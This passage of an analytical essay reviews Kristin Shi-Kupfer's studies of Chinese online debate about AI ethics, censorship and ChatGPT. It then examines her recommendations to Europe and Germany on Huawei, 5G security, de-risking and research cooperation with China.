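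Only 14.2 percent of Zhihu posts made recommendations. The most common, in 28.3 percent of those posts, was that people should adapt and improve themselves. One user recommended learning some programming and quoted Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* on knowing yourself and your enemy. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also saw a Daoist idea in another user's remark that change is eternal, and suggested that culture shapes how people respond to AI. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. If 14.2 percent of 372 posts made recommendations, that is about 53 posts, of which only about 15 advised people to adapt and improve themselves.

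It is also hard to say whether the debate changed policy. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite Megvii, an AI company whose demonstration video showed a system for monitoring pupils' faces and emotions. Weibo users criticised it heavily, and the education ministry later announced that it would regulate AI in schools. They also connect users' concerns with the crackdown on Alibaba and Tencent and with the data protection law of 2021. The link is plausible in the Megvii case but weaker for the crackdown, because the party had its own reasons for bringing these companies under control.

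### The state's own use of AI

In their 2019 report, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg argued that protecting citizens from government overreach was not open to discussion in China. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's 2021 findings largely support this. They sorted the WeChat articles by field, including medicine, cars, media, courts, weapons, schools and jobs, but listed no category for policing or surveillance. Authors writing about biased AI took most examples from abroad, such as an Amazon recruiting program that favoured men. The Chinese examples concerned online shops and their prices.

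Zhu found much the same in academic journals. Scholars most often cited scandals involving Google, Facebook and Microsoft. They discussed surveillance as a matter of privacy, and very few of them used the word "freedom".

Authors can approach the subject through privacy and fairness. Du Junfei, a sociology professor, criticised the health codes, the phone passes China introduced during the pandemic, because many older people could not use them and so lost access to services. He also described how a family had to carry a 94-year-old woman to a bank for facial recognition. Health codes were a government system, but Du objected to the way they excluded people rather than to what the state could learn about them. "Not open to discussion" is therefore slightly too broad, since people could complain about how state technology affected them. But Mao and Shi-Kupfer report no one openly demanding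 limits on the state's power to use it.

Their method may also have missed some critics. They acknowledge that a search for "AI ethics" misses discussions of specific uses such as facial recognition, where complaints about surveillance are likely to appear. They also worked only with posts that censors left online. The 2017 study of political ideas compared surviving posts with deleted ones, but the 2021 study did not, so it cannot show whether people avoided the subject or censors removed their posts.

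Mao and Shi-Kupfer added that the new rules of 2020 and 2021 put no constraints on the government's own use of AI. This overstates what the written rules say, because the data protection law covers state bodies, though with wide exceptions. AI has meanwhile become a tool for controlling debate. Nathan Law, an exiled democracy activist from Hong Kong, describes powerful AI systems as part of Chinese censorship in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026).

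### Why other researchers found less criticism

Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, reached a very different conclusion about WeChat. They studied 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018 and found that WeChat content stayed close to the official line, with much discussion of economic benefits and little critical debate.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of texts. Zeng, Chan and Schäfer looked at writing about AI in general, while Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for "ethics" and "morality", words that people use mainly when they see a problem. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also removed news reports and advertisements, which are usually less critical than opinion pieces. The dates also contribute to the disagreement, because Zeng, Chan and Schäfer stopped in 2018, before most of the academic articles that Zhu counted had appeared.

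Both findings can therefore be right. A critical debate about AI ethics existed, but it was a small part of what Chinese people read about AI. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cannot show that the debate was large, because they analysed 767 texts from six years, on platforms with hundreds of millions of users, and did not measure how many people read them. They call the discussions "extremely lively", which fits the range of opinions better than the amount of discussion.

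Mao and Shi-Kupfer's selection may also make the discussion look more orderly than it was. They discarded very short answers and kept only three for each question on Zhihu, which may have excluded many jokes and angry remarks.

### China Spektrum and ChatGPT

Shi-Kupfer's later work is a useful check because her team searched for an AI product rather than for ethics. From 2022 to 2025 she was managing editor of China Spektrum, a joint project of the University of Trier and MERICS on debates inside China, funded by Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation. According to the university's *China Spectrum* page, the project was meant to give people in Germany the knowledge they need to engage with Chinese debates. MERICS's *Debates beyond the party line* explains that the team followed social media as well as academic work, news and government documents.

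MERICS's issue on AI, *Parteistaatliche Ambitionen treffen auf politische und soziale Herausforderungen* (June 2023), analysed 530 Weibo comments on ChatGPT from December 2022 to March 2023. China had blocked the chatbot, but many people accessed it anyway. About 32 percent of the commenters were optimistic, 15 percent were mainly worried and 53 percent were neutral. Optimists hoped for economic growth and scientific breakthroughs. One worried commenter feared that humanities graduates would find it even harder to get a decent job. Another compared ChatGPT to a middle-aged, self-appointed sage who seems to know everything until he talks about a subject you know yourself.

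The worried share is less than half of what Mao and Shi-Kupfer found on Zhihu, probably mainly because of their search terms. People who write about "AI ethics" usually want to discuss problems, whereas many who wrote about ChatGPT had just tried it and were impressed.

Censorship is another reason. This time the team also looked at deleted posts from the website FreeWeibo. About a fifth of them criticised China's lack of innovation, and nearly another fifth were about politically sensitive questions put to ChatGPT. A popular one was whether Xi Jinping is a dictator. ChatGPT at first answered yes and later gave evasive answers, though the team could not tell who had caused the change.

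Weibo also deleted some posts about unemployment and loneliness, ordinary social worries of the kind that Mao and Shi-Kupfer had found discussed openly on Zhihu. Given these deletions, the true share of worried users was probably above 15 percent. The team thought the authorities tolerated the use of ChatGPT for the time being but did not want the subject to reach a large audience on Weibo. If so, whether a post survives depends on how far it might spread as well as on its content.

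China Spektrum later turned mainly to other subjects. Shi-Kupfer co-wrote a report on China's fragile online spaces for debate in February 2025 and one on debates about the economy, commercial culture and trending topics that November. She and co-author Alexander Davey discussed the second report in the MERICS podcast *Domestic debates on China’s global impact, with Alexander Davey and Kristin Shi-Kupfer* (2025), released on 19 December, and considered whether Chinese people share their government's growing confidence on the world stage. Her newest project, Chinaratrack, analyses policy narratives across different Chinese media channels. It could help with a weakness of the earlier studies, which mostly looked at one or two platforms at a time.

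### Tao Dongfeng and edge-ball writing

Shi-Kupfer later wrote the introduction to a translation of Tao Dongfeng's essay *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age* in the newsletter Sinification. Tao, a professor of Chinese language and literature with liberal political views, warns that AI could lead to a new totalitarianism and also serve as its tool. He writes that a ruler who wants absolute loyalty would no longer need propaganda or threats of violence, because "simply implanting a tiny, completely invisible chip is sufficient."

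This goes well beyond the criticism in the 2021 study, but the Chinese original was still online when Shi-Kupfer wrote. She calls the essay courageous and suggests two reasons it stayed online. The authorities may want to see how people react to it, which fits her team's 2017 finding that open debate helps the leadership learn what people think. Tao is also a master of "edge-ball", a table tennis metaphor for writing at the limit of what censors allow. He draws mostly on foreign material, including books on Nazism and works of fiction, so readers have to make any connection with China themselves.

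Shi-Kupfer's cautious wording makes clear that both explanations are guesses, and nobody outside the censorship system can easily test them. The ChatGPT study suggests another possibility. If censors care about how far a text spreads, they may leave a long essay by a literature professor alone because they expect few people to read it.

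## What she recommends to Europe and Germany

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg devoted the second half of *China's Digital Rise* to Europe. The study grew out of a paper on possible futures that the European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank, commissioned in autumn 2018. That October, experts from government, industry and think tanks met at MERICS to discuss how China would affect Europe's digital environment by 2030.

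Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg argued that Chinese companies were entering Europe's critical infrastructure and that the party-state could press those companies to cooperate. They added that a divided Europe could not bargain effectively with China.

### Huawei's networks and the Duisburg agreement

Huawei, the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment, already supplied 3G and 4G networks in Europe. By 2018 it had at least 23 research centres there and provided more equipment for European 5G trials than any other company. Few rivals could match its prices, so Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg warned that member states could become dependent on a supplier that would be hard to replace.

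Huawei was also selling "smart city" systems, which use connected sensors and cloud computing to manage traffic, waste, policing and other services. In 2018 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Duisburg, an industrial city in western Germany. They planned to connect the city's online services, transport, sensors and communications, and to add 5G and Wi-Fi in a second phase. In Belgrade, Huawei had begun to install video surveillance under an agreement with the Serbian interior ministry.

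Chinese cities use such systems both to improve services and to watch residents. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg complained that European governments had asked very few questions about the long-term risks. Duisburg is weaker evidence of Chinese influence than the mobile networks, though, because its memorandum only stated what the two sides intended to do, and the city let it lapse in 2022.

Huawei cited opinions from international law firms that it did not have to help Chinese intelligence. Many experts thought it could hardly refuse if the party-state pressed it, because China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to cooperate. China also has no independent courts where a company could appeal.

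Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg did not claim to have proof that Huawei had spied for China. According to them, European intelligence agencies worried mainly that they could not reliably detect illegitimate data flows in time. Britain had inspected Huawei's products for years, but in 2018 the board overseeing those inspections expressed doubts for the first time about some security guarantees. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also cited 23 publicly known cyberattacks from China on European targets since 2005, all classified as espionage, though hackers do not need Huawei's equipment for such attacks.

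Arguing from uncertainty is reasonable for a network that operators will use for a decade or more, since proof of spying would come too late to help much. But the argument gives little guidance on where to stop, because the same laws apply to every Chinese company. Some of the dangers did not involve the party-state. Xiongmai, a Chinese manufacturer, recalled some of its products after attackers used malware to take over poorly protected home devices for a large cyberattack.

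Division weakens Europe's bargaining position because a deal that suits one member state can leave the others weaker. In online trade, for example, Alibaba was asking foreign governments to join a platform for cross-border sales, with the Chinese government's support. A European government that joined might get limited access to China's otherwise restricted digital market, while Chinese companies could profit from the whole European market.

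### Four scenarios

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg built four scenarios based on whether China pursues its digital ambitions cooperatively or assertively and whether Europe responds united or divided.

| | China cooperative | China assertive |
|---|---|---|
| **Europe united** | Best case: balanced relations, with European manufacturing skills complementing Chinese platforms | "Competitive": a tougher Europe and a more protectionist China confront each other |
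| **Europe divided** | "No political response": Chinese companies keep expanding faster than Europe can regulate them | Worst case: China leads in key technologies and Europe depends on Chinese or American suppliers |

The best case requires China to end massive state support for its technology companies and to protect data and intellectual property better. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought China was more likely to do this while those companies still needed foreign components.

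In the competitive scenario, Europe's tough stance helps push China towards self-reliance and more espionage. The two questions are therefore less independent than they appear in the grid, because Europe's behaviour can change China's. Neither question covers the United States, although Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought Europe's success would depend partly on its relations with Washington.

As of late 2026, China's behaviour is closest to the competitive scenario. It still pursues self-reliance, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that European manufacturers need. Europe is between united and divided. The EU has passed new laws on trade and security, but member states still differ over how far to restrict Chinese suppliers.

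### Strengthening Europe

Most of the recommendations concern what Europe can do by itself. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wanted member states to assess the risks of 5G suppliers jointly, building on a recent Commission proposal. The EU agreed on a common set of security measures in January 2020 but let each government decide whether to exclude a supplier. Member states were still "far from united" that summer, according to MERICS's *Competing with China in the digital age*, a chapter of a 2020 paper on Europe's China policy. Britain, which had just left the EU, decided to exclude Huawei from its 5G networks completely.

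The Commission named Huawei and ZTE as high-risk suppliers in 2023. Germany did not act until July 2024, when its network operators agreed to remove both companies' components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the companies' management software in the rest of the network, and Huawei antennas can stay. In January 2026 the Commission proposed binding restrictions on high-risk suppliers, which suggests it no longer trusted the voluntary approach.

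Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also suggested attaching conditions to Chinese investors' access to Europe's digital market, so that Europe could bargain for access to China's. The EU has since created tools of this kind, though mostly for trade in general. Its framework for screening foreign investment took full effect in October 2020. A 2022 law allows the EU to exclude companies from public contracts if their home country excludes European companies from its own. The Commission first used it in June 2025, against Chinese makers of medical devices.

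She also recommended closing loopholes in export controls so that European companies would not help build China's surveillance state. Since September 2021, EU governments have been able to require a licence for surveillance technology outside the usual control list if buyers may use it for repression. These controls still depend heavily on exporters finding out and reporting how their customers intend to use the technology.

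The recommendation closest to Shi-Kupfer's own research was to follow Chinese experts' online debates systematically. In 2019, she and Ohlberg wanted European officials to look for weak spots and internal disagreements that they could use in negotiations. Her later project China Spektrum did some of this work publicly, but its purpose was to improve Germans' understanding of China. The University of Trier lists the future of China's chip industry and China's relations with the EU among its subjects. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg did not discuss the risk that their advice could give Chinese censors another reason to shut expert debates down, if the censors learn that foreign governments search them for weaknesses.

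### Engaging China and working with others

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg recommended that Europe keep working with China, but on European terms, in areas such as industrial AI and standards for connected devices. For joint research, they wanted European partners to set red lines and exit options, and to insist on equal access to data and equal rights to publish.

Research funders have taken similar steps, but their rules are less strict. Since 2018, the German Research Foundation (DFG) has required applicants to assess the security risks of their projects, including possible military use. In 2023 it added recommendations on risks in international cooperation. These recommendations help researchers judge their own projects, whereas MERICS called in 2020 for guidelines that would rule out certain partners and technologies.

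Digital issues were also supposed to have priority in talks on an investment agreement between the EU and China. The two sides reached a deal in December 2020, but the European Parliament froze it the following May over the round of Chinese sanctions that also hit MERICS.

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg recommended that Europe work with the United States, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Japan and South Korea to resist China's subsidised industrial policy and agree on rules for privacy and data flows. They also recommended that Europe offer poorer countries an alternative to the Digital Silk Road. The EU launched such a programme, Global Gateway, in December 2021.

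Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also wanted Europe to lead the world on the ethics of AI and data, with the General Data Protection Regulation as its trademark. This is probably the recommendation the EU has followed most closely. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and has banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban addresses a worry in their 2019 report that other countries, even in Europe, might copy parts of China's Social Credit System.

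### Advice to the German government

Since 2019 Shi-Kupfer has also advised Germany through the Sino-German Working Group on Digital Business Models. The federal ministries for economic affairs and for research set it up, according to MERICS. The German economics ministry and China's industry ministry had already signed a memorandum in a related field, intelligent manufacturing, in July 2015, as GIZ's *Sino-German Industry 4.0 Cooperation* explains. "Industrie 4.0" is the German name for connecting machines, products and factories through digital networks.

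Shi-Kupfer was one of seven co-authors of *Chinas digitale Plattformökonomie* (Arcesati, Holzmann and colleagues, 2020). The study examines China's industrial platforms, online systems that collect data from machines and help companies plan production. It draws on Chinese policy documents and research papers, and on consultations with 25 experts from politics, business and research. The economics ministry supported the research, according to the announcement of a MERICS web seminar where she presented it.

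China had ambitious targets but lacked many of the necessary technologies. According to MERICS's English summary, *China's digital platform economy*, China imported almost 80 percent of its high-end sensors, 95 percent of the high-end controllers that run factory machines, and more than 90 percent of its high-end industrial software. In 2018 only about 31 percent of Chinese companies used cloud services, compared with 73 percent in Germany.

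The team thought Germany should use this dependence to demand equal market access and clearer application of China's cyber security rules. It also recommended learning from China's strengths and protecting intellectual property in joint research. It still thought a high level of cooperation on Industrie 4.0 was in Germany's interest.

One of the team's own examples shows how hard it is to combine these aims. From early on, Siemens had supported the development of INDICS, a leading Chinese platform that belongs to the state-owned missile manufacturer CASIC. A year earlier, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had urged Europe to watch how China used civilian research for military purposes. The partnership is an obvious candidate for such scrutiny, even though factory software is not weapons technology.

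### A firmer line since 2020

In 2019, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg discussed how to limit the risks of Huawei equipment, which they expected many networks to use anyway. Shi-Kupfer took a stricter position in *Stellungnahme an den Ausschuss für Menschenrechte und humanitäre Hilfe des Deutschen Bundestags* (Shi-Kupfer 2020), a written statement for a human rights hearing in the German parliament on 17 June 2020. She wrote that it was "not appropriate" for Chinese companies to build digital infrastructure in Europe, mainly because of the politicised legal environment in which they operate and less because of the technical risks.

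She also asked for stricter controls on hardware and software exports, including those to Hong Kong. She proposed that politicians, companies and experts draw up a checklist to keep public money away from Chinese firms that profit from serious human rights violations. She wanted Germany to check whether Chinese systems that recognise masked faces contained German or European parts. She also recommended protection programmes for persecuted activists and funding for bilingual websites run by Chinese journalists and bloggers in Europe.

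The statement and the platform study are compatible, since selling sensors to Chinese factories does not give China access to European networks. Their tone may differ partly because the study was a joint work for an economics ministry, while Shi-Kupfer wrote the statement alone for a human rights committee.

She next criticised the German habit of treating cooperation as good in itself. In *Soft Power und harte Fakten* (2021), Shi-Kupfer and Christian Soffel, her fellow professor of sinology in Trier, urged Germans to give up the mantra "But we have to cooperate with China" and to test joint projects against their own interests and values. They opened with the example of a Hamburg publisher that had apologised for a children's book and destroyed the remaining copies after protests. In the book, a schoolboy says that the coronavirus came from China. They concluded that China's influence in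 Germany depends largely on how readily Germans give in.

They also recommended clearly separating universities from Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres that China supports abroad. Their university had suspended its institute's activities in March 2021 after the Chinese sanctions, and its senate voted in February 2022 to end the partnership, according to the University of Trier's *konzenTRiert* (2022).

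In an interview for the same magazine, Shi-Kupfer called contacts with individual Chinese colleagues very important and valuable. But she thought researchers should suspend or end contacts, especially between institutions, that required massive compromises on their questions, results or public statements. She expected no real easing of tensions unless China first became more pluralistic, which she found almost unimaginable under Xi.

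Her position has therefore become firmer on infrastructure and institutional ties, while her support for personal contacts and for cooperation under clear conditions has changed much less.

### German policy under Scholz and Merz

Germany published its first China strategy in July 2023, under Chancellor Olaf Scholz. It adopted "de-risking", which means reducing dangerous dependence without cutting economic ties. The government told the Bundestag that it was improving coordination of its China policy and that the strategy included a chapter of concrete proposals to EU partners. Both steps resemble the 2019 advice.

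Germany's China strategy had a limited effect. Godehardt (2024), in *The Logic of Germany's China Policy in the Zeitenwende*, found no comprehensive changes in the institutions that deal with China and no long-term goal for the relationship. She described the strategy as more about Germany than about China, because its main concern was to protect Germany as a place to do business.

Economic pressure has since grown. Germany lost around 120,000 industrial jobs in 2025, and many observers consider Chinese competition a main factor, though there are no reliable figures for its share of the losses. According to MERICS's *Germany*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and his coalition share the sense of urgency but appear overwhelmed by other crises. When Merz first visited Beijing as chancellor in early 2026, Deutsche Welle's *How the Tables Are Turning Between Germany and China* (2026) raised doubts about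 his commitment to de-risking, which many German businesses seem to oppose. That July, *Stand des De-Riskings von China* (Özdemir, Cezanne and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the Left Party, asked the government how far de-risking had progressed.

### Objections

Restrictions on Chinese companies and on exports to China could speed up China's move to self-reliance, as the competitive scenario implies. Europe would then lose the leverage that much of Shi-Kupfer's advice depends on. But Cora Jungbluth of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, told a Bundestag hearing that China already had its own de-risking strategy in Made in China 2025, which aims to make China less dependent on foreign products and other countries more dependent on China.

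Jungbluth's point shows that Europe did not start the process, but European restrictions could still accelerate it. If China's dependence is shrinking anyway, Europe has reason to use its leverage early. In 2021 Shi-Kupfer and Soffel were confident that China needed specialised European machinery and would find this dependence hard to end. Germany has since begun to run a trade deficit with China in capital goods, which include machinery. China may still need particular machines, but Germany's bargaining position has weakened.

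Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg acknowledged that Europe also depends on the United States. They called for strategic autonomy, meaning that Europe should be able to decide on digital matters without depending on either China or the United States. They even saw Chinese companies as a possible alternative to dominant American ones. Yet they recommended closer alignment with Washington, because Europe and the United States both have democratic systems and share more interests with each other than with China.

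These aims conflict more in some technologies than in others. In mobile networks, Huawei's main rivals are Ericsson and Nokia, both European, so excluding Huawei does not make Europe more dependent on America. In cloud computing, the largest alternatives are American, so keeping Chinese providers out does little for European autonomy.

It is also doubtful that regulation makes Europe more competitive. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg suggested that strict data protection could help give Europe a competitive edge, but they offered little evidence. China has adopted many European data protection rules, which shows that Europe can influence foreign law but not that its companies win customers as a result. In November 2025 the European Commission itself proposed delaying parts of the AI Act to reduce the burden on companies.

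A later report from Digital Power China, a group of China specialists and engineers from MERICS and other European institutions, puts more weight on industrial strength. In a chapter summarised by Rühlig (2022) in *China's Digital Power*, Maaike Okano-Heijmans and Brigitte Dekker urge the EU to add market power and influence over technical standards to its regulatory power. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had also asked for new ways to finance European digital companies, so the two reports differ mainly in emphasis.

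The consortium is more precise about where Europe is vulnerable. Jan-Peter Kleinhans and John Lee point out that Europe relies increasingly on China to assemble, test and package chips, the last stage of production, while European policymakers have concentrated on the earlier stages. Another chapter finds a greater risk of one-sided dependence in connected devices than in AI. On 5G, Liesbet van der Perre and Tim Rühlig treat Europe's slow rollout as a fundamental obstacle to digital innovation. Governments have to weigh this drawback when they exclude a cheap supplier such as Huawei, and Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg gave it less attention than the security risks.
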